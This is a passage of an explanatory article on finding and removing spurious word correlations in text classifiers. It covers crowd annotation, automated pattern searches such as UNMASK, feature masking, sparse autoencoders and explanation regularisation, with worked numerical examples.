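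The simplicity of the classifiers may explain part of this. The researchers removed very common words before training, and standard lists of such words include "no". If theirs did too, "no problems" became "problems", and the classifier had only that word to learn from. A model that uses context could learn the whole phrase. But the classifiers' simplicity wouldn't explain "fit", which depends on what buyers bother to mention.

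To find such words automatically, Qu and colleagues estimated what people would expect using BART, a language model that can estimate whether one statement follows from another. BART gave the probability that a word is positive in reviews of a given category. They looked at the 200 words with the most positive weights and the 200 with the most negative. A word was paradoxical if its weight was strongly positive but BART's probability was below 0.2, or strongly negative but the probability was above 0.8. They also kept words with probabilities in between, which suggest neither sentiment.

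BART's estimates for 600 words, each judged by five crowd workers, correlated at 0.91 with the workers' judgements. The words ranged from obvious to puzzling, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Still, a developer could use this method to predict cheaply which words a crowd will reject.

### What helped people understand these words

The main experiment used 200 puzzling words and 300 participants, 50 in each of six conditions. For each of four words, participants decided whether it pointed to positive or negative reviews, listed situations in which people would use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence.

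Participants who saw only the word got the direction right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In 25% of their answers, they both gave the right direction and accepted the word as evidence. The table shows where the other five groups, which had some help, did significantly better.

| Help provided | Right direction | Right direction and accepted as evidence | Valid situations listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
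| 25 positive and 25 negative reviews | no | yes | yes |
| Typical phrases | yes | no (p = 0.056) | yes |
| Chart of how many reviews with the word were positive | yes | yes | no |
| Reviews and chart | yes | yes | no |
| Phrases and chart | yes | yes | yes |

People who saw the chart answered correctly, as expected, because the chart shows the direction. They were no better at explaining why, and they didn't find the chart helpful or trustworthy. Qu and colleagues warn that figures alone may lead people to accept a model's reasoning superficially.

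That warning matters more for spurious words, which the experiment did not include. Removing any word in the experiment made the classifier significantly worse, so the correct answer to the question about evidence was always "yes", and someone who accepted everything would have done well. A spurious word like "Spielberg" could pass the same removal test on reviews from the same source, and its chart would show mostly positive reviews.

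The typical phrases could mislead people too. The program that finds them starts with the flagged word and adds neighbouring words until BART is more than 80% sure of the sentiment. For "spielberg", it might return "Spielberg's masterpiece", which sounds like a good reason even though only "masterpiece" conveys the sentiment. People are also good at inventing reasons. Qu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants made up explanations for words that the researchers had highlighted at random.

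These aids can help annotators accept informative words they would otherwise reject, such as some of the 161 words flagged in the IBM study, but nobody has shown that they help people recognise spurious ones. A useful follow-up would show people both kinds of word and count how many spurious ones they accept.

### Informative in one domain, misleading in another

"Minutes" was a positive word in car-product reviews because buyers praised quick installation, but a negative one in pet-product reviews because buyers complained about things that broke within minutes. Although both correlations are real, a classifier trained on one category would associate the word with the wrong sentiment in the other.

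In a made-up example, 70% of car-product reviews containing "minutes" are positive, compared with 30% of pet-product reviews containing it. A classifier trained on the car-product reviews, using only this word, would give every pet-product review containing "minutes" a 0.70 probability of being positive. It would therefore label them all positive and be wrong about 70% of them.

Whether to keep "minutes" therefore depends on where the developer plans to use the classifier. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines an artefact as a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but would not do so in an ideal sample of the task one wants to solve. By that definition, "minutes" is an artefact for a general classifier but not for one that only handles car-product reviews.

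*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, recommends testing every classifier on at least one other dataset without retraining it. It also recommends checking that the accuracy doesn't come mainly from differences in text length. To check a single word, a developer can collect reviews from the new source that contain the word, have people label them, and see whether the word still correlates with the same label.

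Such counts can't always show whether a word is spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that a word can correlate with a label even if changing the word would never change the correct label. A word can also affect the label without correlating with it, as "not" would if it were equally common in praise and complaints. Since nearly every word correlates with the label to some extent, Eisenstein concludes that finding the dangerous correlations requires domain knowledge.

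### Editing a pattern out of the text

An edit that tests whether a model uses a word should not change the correct label. Joshi and colleagues argue that the correct label depends on words like "not", so a model should sometimes change its prediction when those words change.

Ravuru and Srivastava follow this principle in UNMASK, a system from August 2026 that looks for spurious patterns without annotators:

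1. GPT-4o, a language model, reads unlabelled training texts in batches of 40. It proposes up to five patterns per batch and writes each as a line of code that tests whether a text contains the pattern.
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and the system merges near-duplicates.
3. A statistical test keeps patterns that make a label at least 1.5 times as likely, in terms of odds, in two separate parts of the data. The ten best go forward.
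4. The screening described earlier drops patterns that don't seem to draw the model towards wrong answers.
5. GPT-4o rewrites texts so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the original label.
6. If the probability of the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the researchers conclude that the model uses the pattern.

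| Task | Model | Patterns tested | Patterns the model used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural language inference | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| Natural language inference | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| Toxic comments | BERT | 10 | 10 |
| Toxic comments | RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| Sentiment, IMDB film reviews | BERT | 8 | 0 |
| Sentiment, SST-2 | BERT | 5 | 0 |

In natural language inference, the largest effects came from words shared between the two sentences. Editing them out lowered the model's estimated probability that one sentence follows from the other by 11 to 15 points. A person checked 100 rewritten texts from this task and the toxicity task and found that 94 kept their label.

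The results are weaker evidence about any single pattern because GPT-4o removed patterns together when a text contained several, so the effect measured for one may come partly from another. On the toxicity task, when GPT-4o removed only interjections, one of the ten patterns, it was no longer clear that BERT used them.

A negative result can also come from a shortage of examples. Neither model met the criterion for the "always" and "never" pattern from the first section, but the test had only 27 texts. The average fall was 7.4 points, almost the same as the 7.9 points for negation words, which met the criterion with 421 texts. The researchers estimated that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. They think the model probably doesn't use the pattern, but the evidence is far from conclusive.

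UNMASK is also better at showing that a model uses a pattern than at showing that the pattern is spurious. On toxic comments, six of the ten patterns involved words for religion, race or sexual orientation, which people would rightly worry about. But the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which most annotators would presumably accept as reasons to call a comment toxic.

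### Why the sentiment results don't clear names

The 13 sentiment patterns listed words such as "stupid", "worst", "superb" and "excellent". Editing them out changed the probabilities by an average of 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect.

BERT may still rely on "worst" despite this result, because each edit had to preserve the sentiment, so the new text had to express it in some other way. In the made-up classifier from the first section, deleting "boring" from "A boring film" raises the probability of a positive label from 0.18 to 0.50, so the model relies on the word. But if "sleep" had the same weight as "boring", rewriting the sentence as "A film that put me to sleep" would leave the probability at 0.18, and an edit test would show no effect.

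The same test would work well for a director's name. "A boring film from Spielberg" can become "A boring film from a famous director" without any change in sentiment, and the made-up classifier's probability would fall from 0.57 to 0.18. But UNMASK is unlikely to propose the name, because GPT-4o is instructed to look for patterns that recur within a batch. In the experiment with actors' names, a name found in 0.3% of reviews was enough to do serious damage, but a name that rare would appear more than once in fewer than 1% of batches.

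The sentiment test also used one BERT classifier per dataset, each trained once. It shows only that these classifiers did not need particular sentiment words when the rest of the review expressed the same sentiment.

### Numerical ratings that BERT does use

Some IMDB reviewers put a rating such as "8/10" in the text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 of these reviews and tested it on 100 others, all of which contained a rating. They then edited the ratings in three ways.

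| Edit | What happens to "8/10" in a positive review | Predictions that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the rating | It disappears | 9% |
| Subtract it from ten | It becomes 2/10 | 34% |
| Set it to the opposite extreme | It becomes 1/10 | 38% |

So a BERT classifier of IMDB reviews can depend on a surface pattern. This is compatible with UNMASK finding none, because the two results concern different patterns.

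The 9% from removing the rating is the most cautious estimate, because removal leaves the reviewer's own words intact. Changing 8/10 to 2/10 makes the review contradict itself, and a human reader might hesitate too. With 100 reviews, the true figure for removal could plausibly be between about 4% and 16%, and it applies only to reviews that contain a rating.

It's debatable whether the ratings are spurious. A score of 8/10 is a good reason to call a review positive, and most annotators would mark it as relevant. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call it an artefact because they take the task to be judging sentiment from free text that doesn't state the answer. A developer who wants to classify reviews without ratings should worry about the model's dependence on them, but asking the crowd whether "8/10" is relevant won't reveal the problem.

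Annotators also would not always see the rating. A gradient score put a number from 1 to 10 among the five most important words in 64% of the test reviews, and integrated gradients did so in 78%. The researchers got better results by also using the training data. For each test review, one version of their method ranked the training reviews by their similarity to it, as measured with BERT, then listed the words that best separated the most similar from the least similar. A rating appeared among the top five words for 99% of the test reviews. For other versions, the figure ranged from 48% to 98%. All the versions benefited from a test set in which every review had a rating.

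### Comparing a word's importance across datasets

*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used a second dataset to separate spurious words from genuine ones. A genuine word like "great" should matter when a classifier is applied to either film or restaurant reviews, while a director's name may matter for film reviews but should hardly matter for restaurant reviews.

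They began with BERT's attention scores, averaged over all the texts containing a word and normalised to give an importance *I*. Rare words sometimes scored very high by accident, so they applied a penalty:

adjusted importance = log(*I*) − λ / log(1 + *c*)

Here *c* is the number of times the word occurs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They computed this score on both datasets, rescaled each set of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other. The words with the largest differences became candidates. In a made-up example, if "spielberg" scored 0.90 on film reviews and 0.20 on restaurant reviews, the difference would be 0.70, while for "great", with scores of 0.95 and 0.93, it would be 0.02.

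This comparison also flags words that are genuine signals in only one subject, such as "delicious", so the researchers replaced each candidate with similar words and measured the classifier's accuracy again. They reasoned that swapping "delicious" for "tasty" should make little difference, while replacing a spurious word might change the prediction. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive. They dropped candidates whose replacement hardly affected accuracy.

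To check the results, three Mechanical Turk workers saw several example sentences for each word and judged whether the word determined the sentiment in most of them. Their agreement was good, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect. The table shows the share of the top 50 words they judged spurious after each step.

| Dataset | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
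| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The replacement step made the bigger difference on the first two datasets, but people still considered about two thirds of the final candidates from SST-2 genuine. The kitchen reviews were easy because the important words included many brands and objects, such as "Cuisinart" and "utensils". Starting from integrated gradients instead of attention gave similar results on SST-2 and Yelp.

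The workers' question was also a rough test of whether a word is spurious. A word can contribute to the sentiment without determining it, as "problems" does in "no problems". Among the Yelp words, workers confirmed "cannot" as spurious, even though it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### What crowds and automatic searches each miss

The percentages above cover only the words on the list, so they don't show how many spurious words the method missed. Wang and colleagues could measure this in a different task, distinguishing surgeons from other physicians using their biographies. Gender was a misleading clue in that data, and they had a ready-made list of 12 gendered words that a good model should ignore. Nine of them appeared in the method's top 50. That is encouraging, but words like "she" and "his" are far more common than any director's name, so the method may miss more of the rarer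 spurious words.

Ravuru and Srivastava point out that comparing datasets can't reveal a spurious pattern that both contain, and that datasets built with similar annotation procedures often share faults. If both datasets consist of reviews, for example, they are likely to share the pattern of ratings in the text. The comparison also doesn't use correct labels, so it could miss "minutes" if the classifier gave the word similar importance in both categories but was right in only one.

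The table gives the likely result for three patterns. It's an inference from how the methods work, since no study has compared them directly.

| Pattern | Crowd workers judging important words | Comparison across datasets | UNMASK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A director's name | Found, if the attribution ranks it high enough | Found, if the other dataset is about something else | Missed, if the name is rare |
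| A rating such as "8/10" | Missed, because people accept it | Missed, if both datasets contain ratings | Could be found, but wasn't among the ten on IMDB |
| The length of the text | Missed, because it isn't a word | Missed, because it isn't a word | Can be found |

UNMASK found a length pattern in natural language inference: a long second sentence made BERT and RoBERTa more likely to predict that the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted it. Its patterns can also cover whole groups of words. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by their correlation with toxicity, the top ten were all insults, and none referred to a religious, racial or other identity group.

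A developer could combine automatic searches with crowd marks. Annotators would see each candidate word with example sentences from two sources, and the developer would then run an edit test on the words they reject.

If a name is rare, the developer can create more examples by substituting it for other names. Suppose 15 reviews mention Spielberg and 300 mention other directors. Replacing the other directors' names with Spielberg's gives the developer 300 pairs of reviews to compare instead of 15. The reviewers' opinions stay the same, so a consistent rise in positive predictions would show that the model relies on his name.

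## Removing the words or features that people reject

Once a developer has confirmed that a model relies on "spielberg", the most obvious repair is to delete the name. This requires no new reviews or changes to the training procedure, but it only works if the model has nothing equally misleading to use instead.

### Crowd workers clean up a newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this in their 2016 paper on LIME, starting with the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting". Mechanical Turk workers saw ten messages, each with ten influential words chosen by LIME, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The workers had no training in machine learning and didn't know that the researchers would test the result on web pages.

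1. Ten workers marked words. For each worker, the researchers deleted the marked words from the training data and retrained the classifier, which produced ten new classifiers.
2. Five workers examined each of the ten and marked more words, which produced 50 classifiers.
3. The researchers repeated this with the 50, which produced 250.

Average accuracy on the web pages started at 57.3% and rose after every round of deletions, although Ribeiro and colleagues show the size of the gains only in a graph. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so a final classifier took less than 11 minutes of work.

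The gains were larger when the researchers chose messages whose influential words also mattered in many other messages. With these messages, workers deleted an average of 200 words over the three rounds, compared with 157 when the messages were random. Three rounds could show at most 300 different words, so the workers rejected at least two thirds of the words they saw. This classifier was unusually bad; in the IBM study, workers rejected only 9% of the words on which a majority agreed.

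Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) found that deleting words did not help in a sentiment study, reported in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*. They gave 25 people with some machine-learning experience a model each, trained on 400 film reviews. Participants decided whether to keep or delete each of 56 words, after seeing the model's F1 on 100 other reviews with and without that word.

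The participants deleted about 28 words each. Average F1 on the 100 reviews rose from 0.767 to 0.807, but on 2,500 held-out reviews it fell from 0.774 to 0.763, which was not a significant change. The displayed scores probably led people to make choices that suited only those 100 reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues' workers saw no scores, so they couldn't make this mistake.

The study was also a poor test of whether deletion removes spurious correlations. All the reviews came from the same source, so spurious words would still have helped the model's predictions. The model also had about 6,460 features, made up of single words and phrases of two or three words, and each deletion removed only one. After someone deleted "waste", for example, the model could still have used "waste of time".

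### A second classifier that judges words

Wang and Culotta wanted to avoid asking people about every word. They had annotators label a few hundred words as spurious or genuine, then trained a second classifier to predict the label of other words. To describe a word to this classifier, they looked for sentences that use a different word in a similar context:

1. Take a sentence that contains the word, and keep up to five words on each side of it.
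2. Use BERT to represent this context as a list of numbers, and find the most similar context in a sentence that doesn't contain the word.
3. Subtract the second sentence's label from the first's, counting positive as 1 and negative as −1.
4. Average the differences over all the sentences that contain the word.

The average is an estimate of the word's treatment effect, meaning how much the word itself changes the label. Two of their matches show the idea:

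| Word | Word in the closest match | Context they share | Labels of the two sentences | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| refreshing | rare | "it's … to see a movie that" | 1 and −1 | 2 |
| spielberg | kevin | "under the direction of …" | 1 and 1 | 0 |

The estimate depends on the quality of the matches. Suppose 90% of the sentences containing "spielberg" are positive, so their labels average 0.8. If the matches were no better than random sentences, half of them positive, their labels would average 0. The name would then get a treatment effect of 0.8 despite being spurious. Wang and Culotta therefore also gave the second classifier information about the quality of the matches, along with the word's weight in the original sentiment model. For film reviews, the average similarity of the matches was a stronger sign of a genuine word than the treatment effect.

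The table reports AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Words to judge | Trained on words from the same dataset | Trained on words from the other dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 0.657 | 0.699 |

The classifier worked about as well on a new dataset as on the one it was trained on, so a developer might not need to label new words for every project. But it isn't accurate enough to delete words without a person checking them. When it was trained on book reviews and applied to film reviews, the five words it scored as most likely to be spurious were "visceral", "mike", "unintentional", "strange" and "intelligent", though most people would call "intelligent" praise. Wang and Culotta attribute many of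 the errors to words that were too rare to have good matches.

They then deleted words from the sentiment model, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They measured worst-case performance on the minority group, the texts in which a spurious word points to the wrong label. The model's AUC on this group rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for book reviews. On the majority group, where the spurious words point to the right label, AUC fell by about 20 points in both datasets. Performance on the two groups combined gradually declined because the majority group was larger.

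Whether this is a good trade depends on where the developer will use the model. Suppose deletion lowers accuracy by 20 points on favourable reviews that mention Spielberg and raises it by 20 points on unfavourable ones, and that 90 of 100 such reviews are favourable. The model would get 18 more favourable reviews wrong and two more unfavourable ones right. If a new source had 50 of each, the gains and losses would cancel out. Deletion would improve overall accuracy only if most reviews mentioning Spielberg were unfavourable, although a developer might accept a loss to avoid mistakes that always fall on the same kind of text.

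### When other words take over

In a linear model, setting a word's weight to zero removes only that word's contribution. Other features may still identify the same director. Suppose that "steven" and "spielberg" always occur together in the training data. Then only the sum of their weights affects the predictions, and training with the usual penalty on large weights splits the made-up classifier's weight of 1.8 equally between them. The table shows what happens to "A boring film from Steven Spielberg", in which "boring" has a weight of −1.5.

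| | Weight of "steven" | Weight of "spielberg" | p(positive) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| "Spielberg" set to zero | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 |
| "Spielberg" deleted, model retrained | up to 1.8 | none | up to 0.57 |

Setting the weight to zero corrects the prediction, but retraining can undo the correction, because "steven" now predicts the label as well as the two words did together. In the newsgroup data, Ribeiro and colleagues found that when they removed the message headers, which contained words like "Posting", the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters instead. This is a good reason to ask annotators again after each retraining, as the researchers did.

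Replacements for a removed word are harder to find in a neural network. The network can combine several words that predict little on their own, such as the characters and settings of Spielberg's films, so a list of single words may not show what has replaced his name.

Deletion also harms a network more than a linear model, because a network can use context that a linear model ignores. Wang and Culotta note that "joke" is positive when a reviewer praises someone's funny jokes but negative in "This movie is a joke". A linear model gives both uses the same weight, so it loses little when the word is removed. A network could learn to distinguish them, but only if the word remains in the reviews. Penalising the network's reliance on the word during training, instead of deleting it, keeps it there.

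### Switching off parts of a network

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) had people judge the patterns a network had learned, instead of deleting words. Their small convolutional networks turn each text into 30 numbers, called hidden features. Each feature responds to certain phrases of two to four words. The final layer then calculates the probability of each label from these features.

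For every feature, the researchers made a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it, with the strongest in the largest type. Ten Mechanical Turk workers judged which label, if any, each cloud suggested. If the workers' answer didn't match the way the network used the feature, the researchers could switch it off with a mask:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

Here *f* is the list of feature values, *W* contains a weight for every combination of feature and label, and *b* contains a constant for each label. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The mask *Q* has the same shape as *W*, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by the matching entry in *Q*. The entries all start at 1, and setting a feature's column to 0 disconnects that feature from every label.

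In this made-up network with three features and *b* = 0, the workers have rejected the middle one:

| | Responds to "enjoyable film" | Responds to "from Spielberg" | Responds to "boring film" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight for positive | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.75 |
| Weight for negative | −0.60 | −0.90 | 0.75 |
| Entries in the mask | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"A boring film from Spielberg" activates the second and third features, each with a value of 1. Without the mask, the positive score is 0.15 and the negative score −0.15, so the probability of a positive label is 0.57. With the mask, the scores are −0.75 and 0.75, and the probability falls to 0.18.

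After switching features off, the researchers retrained *W* on the original data but kept the features fixed. The network therefore couldn't learn a new feature to detect the director's name, although it could put more weight on a remaining feature that also responded to the name.

The first experiment tested whether people can judge the features. The researchers trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would be poor. They ranked the features by the workers' ratings and switched off ten at a time. The results are averages over three networks. Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over the labels.

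| Features switched off | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.732 |
| Ten highest rated | 0.676 |
| Ten in the middle | 0.710 |
| Ten lowest rated | 0.743 |

The order matches the workers' ratings, which suggests that they understood the word clouds. But the improvement from removing the worst features is small compared with the variation between networks. In a second task, sorting reviews by product type, removing the lowest-rated features reduced the score from 0.829 to 0.821.

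The second experiment tested whether people could reduce gender bias in networks that distinguished surgeons from nurses by their biographies, or abusive tweets from harmless ones. The researchers measured how far the error rate for texts mentioning men differed from the overall rate, did the same for texts mentioning women, and added the two differences. A lower sum means less bias.

| Task | Who chose the features | Average number switched off | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
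| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgeon or nurse | Nobody | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| | Crowd workers | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| | One strict annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive tweets | Nobody | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| | Crowd workers | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| | One strict annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The workers reduced the bias in the first task but increased it in the second. Many features responded to phrases that combined gender with real evidence of abuse, such as "these girls are terrible". Workers reasonably judged these phrases relevant, so they left the features on. The strict annotator switched off every feature that prominently involved gendered words, which reduced the bias but also removed useful evidence. Neither choice is fully satisfactory, because annotators can't switch off the bad evidence in a feature without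 also losing the good.

The third experiment tested whether the networks work better on new data. The researchers returned to the newsgroup messages and also trained a sentiment network on clothing reviews. Workers switched off an average of 14.3 features in the newsgroup networks and six in the sentiment networks.

| Trained on | Tested on | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
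| Newsgroup messages | Newsgroup messages | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup messages | Web pages about religion | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |

The researchers had removed the headers from the newsgroup messages, and the networks had learned names such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. Switching off such features improved the results on web pages considerably. The sentiment networks needed less repair. One rejected feature responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appeared in favourable clothing reviews but gave no reason for the opinion. In their later survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that the method works better on serious faults than on less obvious ones like this.

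It also becomes expensive for larger models. With ten judgements per feature, a network with 30 features needs 300 judgements, while the basic version of BERT, with 768 features in its last layer, would need 7,680.

The word clouds were also less informative for another type of network, the bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions. On restaurant reviews, switching off its ten highest-rated features lowered the macro F1 only from 0.799 to 0.798. The score stayed above 0.76 even with any two of the three groups of ten switched off. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues infer that the features contained a lot of duplicate information. If so, switching off one feature that responds to a director's name may leave others that also respond to it.

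### Separating mixed features

Later researchers tried to split mixed features into simpler ones before asking people to judge them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each of these features tends to have a narrower meaning than a single neuron, or unit, of the original network.

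The researchers tested the idea on a classifier that had to distinguish professors from nurses. They made the problem difficult by using training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They then identified 67 features that influenced the classifier's predictions, looked at the texts that activated each one, and switched off the 55 they considered irrelevant to the profession.

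On test data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. Accuracy on the group the classifier did worst on, such as male nurses, rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, and retraining raised it to 89.0%. A classifier trained on balanced data from the start reached 91.9% on its worst group.

The researchers couldn't do the same with neurons because almost none had a meaning they could recognise. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to switch off, accuracy on the worst group was only 41.5%.

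The researchers judged the features themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that crowd workers could do it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model as the judge instead. The autoencoders' scores were similar with and without its judgements (a correlation of 0.81), so the judge may have added little in that test. People chose the features again in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), whose method needed fewer features and much less computing time than the one from 2024.

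### Finding an actor's name inside GPT-2

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, the 2025 study that tied actors' names to praise or criticism in film reviews, applied this kind of repair to GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers first looked for the parts of the model that responded to the planted names:

1. Run the model on a review that contains a planted name.
2. Run it on the same review with a neutral name of the same length.
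3. Repeat the first run, but replace the output of one part of the model with its output from the second run.
4. Measure how much the difference between the scores for the two labels changes.

The largest changes came from a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one word to another. The most important head attended more to the planted names than to random ones and pushed the prediction towards the associated label. An earlier part of the model, which processes each word separately, supplied most of the information about the name.

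The researchers switched off the heads that pushed most strongly towards a label. The table shows the model's accuracy on reviews with the original actors' names and on the same reviews with a misleading name.

| Reviews | Name in the review | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Original actor | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Actor associated with criticism | 62.9% | 81.4% |
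| Negative | Original actor | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Actor associated with praise | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The repair had almost no effect on the original reviews, and it reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. Most of the remaining loss was in negative reviews, where the favourable name still lowered accuracy by 11 points. The researchers warn that heads in later layers can compensate for those switched off, much as "steven" can replace "spielberg" in a linear model.

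They also used their findings to build an attribution method that scores each word by how much it pushes the prediction towards a label through the important heads. In one real review with no planted name, part of the name "Tarantino" scored highest. A developer could show high-scoring words to annotators and switch off heads only if the annotators rejected the words that activated them.

This would be harder with rarer names. When the researchers planted the names in fewer training reviews, more parts of the model became involved, and the most important head no longer clearly distinguished the planted names from random ones. At the lowest frequencies, the names reduced accuracy only slightly, so there was less to repair.

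## Training a model to weigh words as annotators do

Deleting "spielberg" from every review, or switching off the parts of a network that respond to it, can also remove information the model needs. Explanation regularisation keeps the word in the text but penalises the model during training when its attributions differ from human rationales.

### The penalty for one sentence

Ordinary training minimises a classification loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Explanation regularisation minimises a sum:

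total loss = classification loss + λ × mismatch

The mismatch measures how far the attributions are from the annotators' marks, and the developer sets its weight, λ (lambda). Many researchers use attention as the attribution, despite its weaknesses, because a transformer computes it anyway.

Suppose that the last layer of a network divides its attention among the words of "A boring film from Spielberg" as in the table below. Annotators marked only "boring", so the target puts all the attention there. (The numbers are made up.)

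| | A | boring | film | from | Spielberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Squared difference | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.36 |
| Attention after one training step (rounded) | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

The squared differences add up to 1.015, and dividing by the five words gives a mismatch of 0.203. If the network gives the correct, negative label a probability of 0.43, the classification loss is −ln(0.43) = 0.84. The total loss is then 1.05 with λ = 1, mostly from the classification loss, and 2.87 with λ = 10, mostly from the attention mismatch.

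The last row shows how the penalty changes the model. A transformer computes a score for each word and turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The derivative of the mismatch is −0.081 with respect to the score of "boring" and +0.092 with respect to the score of "Spielberg". Training moves each score opposite to its derivative, so "boring" gains attention and "Spielberg" loses it. After one large step (five times the derivative), the mismatch falls from 0.203 to 0.128. The other three words also gain a little attention, although nobody marked them, because the share that "Spielberg" loses is spread over all the other words.

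In a real network, the scores come from parameters that all the reviews share, so marks on one review also affect the attention in others. The classification loss may conflict with the marks. If 90 of 100 training reviews that mention Spielberg are favourable, attending to his name reduces that loss, and λ determines whether the loss or the marks have more influence on the attention.

*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared the mean squared error with five other measures of mismatch. One of these, order loss, requires only that every marked word gets a higher attribution than every unmarked word. The paper recommends it for rationales that contain mistakes, but it's a poor choice for removing a spurious word. If the marked word "boring" had 0.45 of the attention and the unmarked word "Spielberg" had 0.40, the order loss would be zero.

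Texts without marks need separate treatment, because there is nothing to steer the attention towards. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), for example, applies its penalty only to offensive or hateful texts that have marks.

### Early gains on reviews from new sources

The first results with neural networks suggested that rationales help mainly on out-of-domain tests. Across two tasks and six datasets, Joshi, Chan and colleagues found that explanation regularisation made little difference on texts from the same source as the training data but could greatly improve performance on texts from other sources. Marking rationales also improved out-of-domain performance more than spending the same time labelling more texts.

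Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues found a similar pattern with a related technique in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (2021), where "feature feedback" means rationales. They trained BERT and ELECTRA, a similar language model, on 1,200 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had collected from IMDb. Each model had to predict both the review's label and which words the annotators had marked, from the same internal representation of the text. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs.

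| Model | Test reviews | No marks | 25% of training reviews marked | All marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | IMDb | 85.9% | 87.7% | 89.9% |
| BERT | Amazon | 78.1% | 85.3% | 83.5% |
| BERT | Yelp | 86.8% | 86.9% | 85.7% |
| ELECTRA | IMDb | 93.2% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| ELECTRA | Amazon | 72.8% | 79.0% | 75.5% |
| ELECTRA | Yelp | 79.0% | 84.5% | 84.6% |

Katakkar and colleagues summarise these results as no gain on IMDb and a gain of about six points on both Amazon and Yelp with a quarter of the reviews marked. That summary fits ELECTRA well, but BERT improved on IMDb, gained seven points on Amazon, and gained nothing on Yelp. Marking the other three quarters of the reviews brought no further benefit on Amazon or Yelp.

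The marks also made the results more consistent. The standard deviation of BERT's accuracy on Amazon across runs fell from 4.9 points with no marks to 1.2 points with a quarter of the reviews marked. Part of the average gain may therefore come from avoiding a few bad runs.

Training with the marks brought no comparable benefit in natural language inference. BERT's results were about the same with and without them, and ELECTRA's F1 on a collection of unfamiliar sentence pairs fell from 86.5 to 81.9. This is likely because the marks for this task are less selective. Annotators marked 80% of the vocabulary of the inference data at least once, compared with only 21% for the film reviews. A word that shows a contradiction in one pair of sentences may show agreement in another, unlike a word such as "amazing", which nearly always suggests praise.

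Katakkar and colleagues suggest that the film-review marks help on other kinds of reviews because many of the marked words also occur there and keep their meaning. This explanation fits Yelp better than Amazon, even though Amazon is where both models improved. Yelp reviews contained 78% of the marked words, and 65% of those were associated with the same label as on IMDb. For Amazon the figures were 46% and 48%, and the second is about what chance would produce with two labels.

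### XMD: clicking on words to retrain a model

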